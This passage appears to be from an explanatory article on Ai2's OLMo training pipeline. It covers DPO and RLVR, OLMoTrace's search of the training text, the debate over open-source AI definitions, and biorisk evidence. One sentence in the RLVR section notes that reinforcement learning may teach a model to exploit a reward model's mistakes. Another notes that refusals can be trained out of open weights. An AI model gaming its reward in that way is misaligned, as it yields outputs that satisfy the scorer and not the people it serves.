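Other models write many of those examples. To get variety, Ai2 gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked it for a mathematics problem suited to each. OLMo 2's collection contained 939,104 prompts, which fits the tutorial's advice well. Because OLMo 2 was an English model, Ai2 tried leaving out examples in other languages, but the model's average score fell by about half a point.

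### Direct preference optimization

Fine-tuning shows the model good answers. DPO also shows it worse ones, using pairs of responses to the same prompt. Let *a* be the change in the log-probability of the better response since this stage began, and *b* the change for the worse response. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(β(*a* − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the start nothing has changed, so *a* and *b* are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of the better response by 2 and lowers that of the worse one by 3. With β at 0.1, the loss becomes −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47.

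The loss depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*. It would be the same if the better response had become less likely by 1 and the worse one by 6, so DPO can improve the model's ranking of two answers without making the good one more likely. DPO's advantage over the older form of RLHF is simplicity. It learns from the pairs directly, while the older form trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer and then uses that model's scores for reinforcement learning.

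A person or an AI model still has to choose the better response. In the Interconnects post accompanying his re-recorded talk, Lambert estimates that each judgement costs about $5 to $20 from a person and less than a cent from an AI model. Ai2 used 366,700 prompts for the smaller OLMo 2, so one human judgement per prompt would have cost between $1.8 million and $7.3 million. AI judgements would have cost less than $4,000 by Lambert's estimate.

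For each prompt, Ai2 collected responses from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. Ai2 used the response with the highest average rating as the better one and picked the worse one from the rest. Sánchez Hernández describes using an AI judge as a trade-off between bias and noise. An AI judge is more consistent than a group of people, but its biases recur across the whole collection.

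Ai2's 366,700 prompts are also well short of the million suggested at the tutorial. In *Tülu 3*, his post announcing the recipe, Lambert said he expected preference datasets to grow to about the size of fine-tuning datasets, so the tutorial's suggestion was probably advice about where the method was heading.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In the last step, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. Ai2 calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training aims to maximise the average of

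*v*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

where *v* is a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before this stage. The part after the minus sign penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, which helps to keep it from ruining its other abilities in pursuit of the reward.

RLVR needs answers that a program can check reliably. A program can compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or count whether a reply has the requested number of paragraphs. It can't reliably check the quality of a poem or of advice about a difficult conversation. A reward model can score those, but it makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning may teach the language model to exploit them. RLVR greatly reduces that risk, but it can't be used for most of the tasks people care about.

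The model also has to succeed some of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Ai2 used a version called GRPO, which generates 16 answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't show which answer to favour. Soldaini said in the interview that reinforcement learning is very hard if the model's answers are completely random, which is one reason to teach some mathematics earlier.

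Walsh and colleagues tested OLMo 2 after each stage of the Tülu 3 recipe. The averages below cover ten tests.

| OLMo 2 model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 51.4 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
| 13 billion | 56.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| 32 billion | 61.7 | 68.8 | 68.8 |

DPO added between 4.5 and 7.1 points. RLVR added at most 1.4, which is consistent with the gain of about 1% in Sánchez Hernández's notes. Much of DPO's improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10.2 to 27.9. One OpenAI model scores that test and another chose the training pairs, so some of the gain may reflect preferences the two models share.

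RLVR helped most with the skills it rewarded. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 5.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 4.0 on MATH, a harder set. Its GSM8K score was disappointing after the first round of RLVR, so Ai2 ran a second round on GSM8K's training questions and a third on MATH's. In Interconnects' *OLMo 2 and building effective teams for training language models*, Lambert wrote that reinforcement learning often needs several attempts with different random seeds, and that Ai2 gained a few points overnight by letting more of these attempts run longer. The largest model's safety score fell from 91.9 to 85.9 during RLVR, which did not reward safety.

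Tülu 3 and Meta's own adaptation both started from the same Llama 3.1 base, so they can also be compared directly. In Walsh and colleagues' tests, Ai2's 8-billion-parameter version averaged 60.7 and Meta's 59.1. Lambert put Tülu 3's cost at more than $1 million, with a team of about 20, and guessed that Meta had spent over $50 million on adapting Llama 3.1, with about 200 people. Meta was building a product for many more uses than these ten tests cover, but the result shows that a small team with AI feedback and a good base model could match Meta's scores on them. Ai2 then applied the recipe to Llama's 405-billion-parameter model, mainly to see whether RLVR and Ai2's software would work at that size, according to Ai2's *tulu 3 405B*.

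### Reasoning models

The tutorial took place three months after OpenAI previewed o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning suits such models because a program can reward the final answer without anyone having to write out the reasoning. In early 2025, Lambert estimated that adaptation methods could account for 40% or more of the computing for o1-style models.

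Olmo 3 let Ai2 measure this change in its own work. Its Think models reason at length, while its Instruct models answer more directly. Heineman lists the stages for Think as pretraining, mid-training, training on long documents, fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, DPO and RLVR. The adaptation methods come in the same order as in Tülu 3, but RLVR contributes much more.

Morrison and colleagues report that RLVR raised Olmo 3's scores over DPO by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning. These are selected tests, so the gains aren't directly comparable with OLMo 2's ten-test averages, but they suggest that reinforcement learning contributes more than a final 1%.

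Adaptation also took more computing. After the stages they shared, the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 96,561 chip-hours to adapt and the Instruct model took 7,128. Most of the difference came from writing answers. During RLVR, OLMo 2's answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, while Olmo 3 Think's averaged more than 10,000 and could reach 32,768. Long answers are slow to write because a model produces one token at a time, and the chips that update the weights spent about three-quarters of their time waiting. Writing the answers used 87% of the energy for Think's DPO and RLVR.

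Even so, pretraining used much more computing than post-training. DPO and RLVR took about 8% of the chip-hours in the final runs behind the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Morrison and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took 17% of the computing for the whole Olmo 3 project, including experiments but excluding the generation of training data. That is well below Lambert's estimate of 40%, which was for a different kind of developer.

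According to Ai2's technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the Think model narrowed the gap to Qwen 3's open-weight 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after training on about a sixth as many tokens. It is less clear how much of its ability came from reinforcement learning. In the OLMo 2 interview, Lo described adaptation as "elicitation", meaning that it draws out what the model has already learned. Lambert was coming to agree but thought that enough extra training could also add abilities, and he treated o1 as a different case.

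## The case for publishing the whole pipeline

Outsiders can investigate whether reinforcement learning gave Olmo 3 new abilities, because Ai2 published the training text and the checkpoints from before that stage. They can't do the same with OpenAI's o1. The tutorial's argument for openness depends on this difference.

### The argument

In the abstract on NeurIPS's page, the speakers argue that there is a need for models that are both powerful and truly open, because the leading developers are secretive and because biases and risks need to be studied.

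Few people would dispute that the leading developers are secretive, but the claim about biases and risks is too broad, because researchers can measure many of them from outside. With paid access to a closed model, they can test whether it gives women worse medical advice or helps with fraud. But they can't find out which part of the training caused a problem, or change that part and see whether the problem goes away.

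The conclusion also assumes, without the speakers defending it, that studying OLMo helps explain models like GPT-4o. It does so only to the extent that OpenAI built GPT-4o in a similar way, which outsiders can't check. This may be why the speakers asked for powerful open models, since a weak model may never show the behaviour that worries people in a strong one.

Soldaini made a broader case in their Latent Space talk. They said that large areas of research could not happen without open models. One is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what calculations inside a model produce its answers. They also argued on practical grounds that local models do some jobs much better, such as retrieving documents, and that a model on the user's own machine doesn't change without warning.

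Most of these reasons justify releasing only the weights. An interpretability researcher can study Llama without knowing what Meta trained it on, and a business that wants a stable model doesn't need training logs. Soldaini wanted to publish the rest so that other developers could reuse any part of the recipe. Heineman adds that researchers need more than weights to trace a model's behaviour to its pretraining text or to study how it gains and loses knowledge during training.

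### What others did with the parts

Soldaini gave two examples of reuse. In the first, Nous Research, which builds open models, used Dolma to repeat BitNet, a Microsoft experiment in which each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the model needs much less memory. Nous trained a billion-parameter model on the first 60 billion tokens of Dolma. In the second, Ai2 took most of OLMo 2's pretraining text from DCLM instead of repeating DCLM's work.

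Both borrowers needed only training data, so they would have benefited just as much from a developer that published its corpus and kept its training code secret. A comparison with Amber helped Ai2 repair its failed 70-billion-parameter recipe. This is better evidence for publishing everything, because Ai2 needed both Amber's data and its training setup.

Reuse has continued since the talk. For Olmo 3, Ai2 replaced DCLM's web text with its own. But according to Heineman's slides, it also switched to newer code and math collections made by others, and to the quality filter from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset by the AI company Hugging Face. Soldaini says outsiders have also applied Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe to Alibaba's Qwen models.

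### Tracing answers to the training text

Ai2 itself demonstrates what open data allows with OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages from OLMo's answers in the model's training text. Soldaini and Groeneveld are among its many authors. The tool searches everything that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

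Ai2 prepares for this by sorting every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. To look up a passage, the program repeatedly halves the list until it finds where the passage would belong, and the longest match is always right beside that place. Ai2 puts at most 500 billion tokens in one list, and searching a list of that size takes about 39 halvings. The program runs one search from each token in the answer and keeps the longest matches that don't run past the end of a sentence.

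Most matches are common phrases. To find the interesting ones, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. On 98 conversations with an average answer of 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds.

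The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. When a human expert scored them from 0 to 3 for relevance, the first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Ai2 then adjusted the settings using GPT-4o as the judge, which raised GPT-4o's score for the first document from 1.73 to 1.82.

A match also doesn't show that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one of OLMo's calculations, ending in 210, word for word in the adaptation data. OLMo may have memorised that line, but 210 is also the right answer, so a model that could do the arithmetic would have written much the same thing. Some methods estimate a document's influence, but they need too much computing power to use on trillions of tokens.

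The tool can also miss a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share.

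*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared language models' moral judgements across languages and used OLMoTrace's settings to check whether the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was repeating moral arguments from its training text. In every language, the model copied little. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the reasoning before the decision, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision.

The low overall figure is useful evidence against wholesale copying, and nobody could have obtained it for a closed model. The 1% figure is less informative because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it, and OLMoTrace discards short, common phrases. It would rarely find a match in a decision even if the model had learned that decision from a particular page.

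Access to the training text is more clearly necessary for judging test scores. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, researchers pretrained models on web text mixed with a known number of copies of the MATH test. A single copy pushed the loss below the lowest value they predicted for any amount of training on clean text. Someone who can't search the training text might not find that copy.

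### Whether a description of the data is enough

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, published its first definition of open source AI. Soldaini liked much of it. It requires developers to make the weights available, release the code under an open-source licence and allow every kind of use. Llama doesn't meet the definition because Meta's licence restricts how people may use the model and what they may name models built from it.

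But a developer doesn't have to publish the training data, only describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Soldaini called the terms "sufficiently detailed" and "equivalent" fuzzy, and pointed out that following the description might cost $10 million. They conceded that open-source licences have never guaranteed affordability.

The Initiative's defence is that developers often can't lawfully share their training data. A hospital may let a developer use patient records but not publish them, and some countries allow training on copyrighted text but not redistributing it. The Initiative feared that requiring developers to release all their data would confine open source AI to a niche. Ai2's own difficulties with copyright and consent show that this concern is real.

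The two sides want the definition for different purposes. A good description may be enough for someone who wants to copy a filtering method, but OLMoTrace has to search the exact text. Rebuilding the corpus from a description would not recover that text, because web pages change and disappear. Soldaini's stricter standard is therefore right for research on where a model's behaviour comes from, even if it is too strict as a general definition of open source.

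Lambert still uses the stricter meaning. In *Open Language Models*, a 2026 Harvard lecture, he defines open source as weights plus training data and code. He gives Nvidia's Nemotron models as an intermediate case because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their data.

### Who can afford to use a recipe

A published recipe helps only people who have the computing power to follow some of it. In the Latent Space talk, Soldaini said that researchers were more constrained in 2024 than in 2023, and estimated roughly how many GPUs, the chips used for training, are needed for research on each stage.

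| Stage | GPUs needed, by Soldaini's estimate |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,000 to do something useful; preferably 10,000; at least 50,000 for the best models |
| Post-training | From 8 upwards; around 10,000 to reproduce o1 |
| Running models | Very few |
| Evaluation | At least 1 |

Ai2's figures suggest that a developer can manage with fewer chips if it doesn't need to match the best models. The smaller OLMo 2 took about 200,000 chip-hours to pretrain, or just over eight days on 1,000 chips. Adapting the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took 96,561 chip-hours, or about four days on 1,000 chips. The same adaptation would take more than 16 months on the eight chips at the bottom of Soldaini's range.

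Low-budget post-training has since fallen further behind what the leading companies do. Lambert warned in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that complete, frontier-level post-training was quickly becoming as inaccessible as pretraining was in early 2023. He showed estimates from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

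Ai2's latest answer is a set of models small enough to experiment on. *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, all built to the same recipe. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese summary, the release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. A researcher can start from one of these, change the recipe and run only the rest of the training. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the largest model raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 37.4% to 77.3%, so even a model of this size can be useful for studying reinforcement learning. It is uncertain whether findings from these models hold for models hundreds of times larger, as Ai2's own trouble with small-scale tests showed.

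### Misuse

Soldaini was most combative about safety. They accepted that AI has risks, but thought these came from familiar problems with software and its use in sensitive fields such as medicine. They objected to lobbyists presenting AI as an alien technology that might destroy humanity. They called the fear that open models would help people make biological weapons "a lobbying ploy" and said rigorous research had shown it was unfounded.

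They credited some of that research to people at the AI company Cohere, so they probably meant *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Peppin and colleagues, which had appeared that month. Peppin and colleagues were more cautious than Soldaini. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but that the existing studies were immature and future models would need better studies.

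The evidence since then is mixed. Götting and colleagues' *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory work correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make such a weapon.

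Practical work is harder than answering questions. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of the novices with language models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, which is no meaningful difference. This supports Soldaini's view of the models they were discussing. It is less reassuring about the much stronger models of late 2026, and a developer that turns out to be wrong can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

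Soldaini also said, as a personal opinion, that the open-model community had "dodged a bullet" with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or very costly damage. Its supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought companies should not decide for themselves how much care was enough. Opponents feared that companies would stop publishing model weights because no developer could take responsibility for what strangers did with them.

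The bill would not have affected Ai2 directly. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eightieth of that. Even Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was below the limit. But Ai2 depends on other developers' open models for training examples and comparisons, and Meta might have decided not to release a larger successor. Newsom's objection was almost the opposite of Soldaini's, since he thought the bill might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

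Some developers now try to reduce the danger by changing the training data. Refusals taught during adaptation are easy to remove from an open model, because anyone can train the weights further. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead removed text about biological threats before pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted training on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

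That is a large improvement, but the barrier is still modest. By the tutorial's rule, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 12 hours on one H100 at the speed Groeneveld reported. Finding that much relevant text may be harder than paying for the computing. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it.

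This kind of filtering weakens the idea that openness and safety simply conflict. Most of the danger comes from publishing capable weights. Publishing the training text as well gives an attacker little more, but it lets outsiders check what the developer removed. Soldaini has also worked on this problem, co-authoring *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025), which trains a model to read harmful text without learning to write it.

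### Fully open models in late 2026

The tutorial made the case for models that were powerful as well as open, but fully open models have fallen behind in capability. In the Harvard lecture, Lambert's list of the main fully open models ends with Olmo 3, from November 2025. His list of open-weight models continues into 2026 with releases from Chinese companies, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August. The best open-weight models are behind the closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

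Olmicro doesn't close the gap, and Ai2 didn't design it to. oaoage notes that Olmicro trails other small base models that focus on math and code, and that newer models such as Qwen3.5 score higher overall on texts of 32,000 tokens.

Money is one cause. Soldaini said in Vancouver that open models were expensive and risky to build, and that companies released theirs for commercial reasons that might not last. The licences of 2026 partly support this. According to Lambert, Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 and earn more than $20 million. Ai2 also made mistakes. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that it reacted too slowly to reasoning models, although it had been doing similar work with Tülu 3.

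Ai2 still describes full openness as its purpose. On 30 November 2026 it announced four releases in a week, beginning with Olmicro, and said that outsiders had used its earlier releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. The next day it published a 4-billion-parameter research agent, which it also calls fully open in *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (2026). These releases are useful to researchers, but they are far from rivalling the best open-weight models.

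Ai2 may not have the people or the money for one. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026, and GeekWire reported that Peter Clark, a founding member, would replace him for the time being. According to Particle News' *Microsoft hires Ai2's Ali Farhadi and UW researchers for Suleyman's superintelligence team* (2026), Clark said that work on OLMo would continue with support from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation, and another funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, now asks Ai2 to submit proposals and favours applied projects.

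Farhadi is now at Microsoft, on the same team as Soldaini, Lo and Groeneveld. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team* lists ten former Ai2 people on the team, but not Bhagia. Microsoft wants the team to build its own frontier models so that it depends less on OpenAI, a different aim from giving researchers a model whose parts they can examine. Of the four, Lambert is most clearly still pursuing the programme. He now runs Trillium Labs, and told an audience at Cornell in November that open researchers could still do frontier-level post-training, given a lot of funding and commitment.
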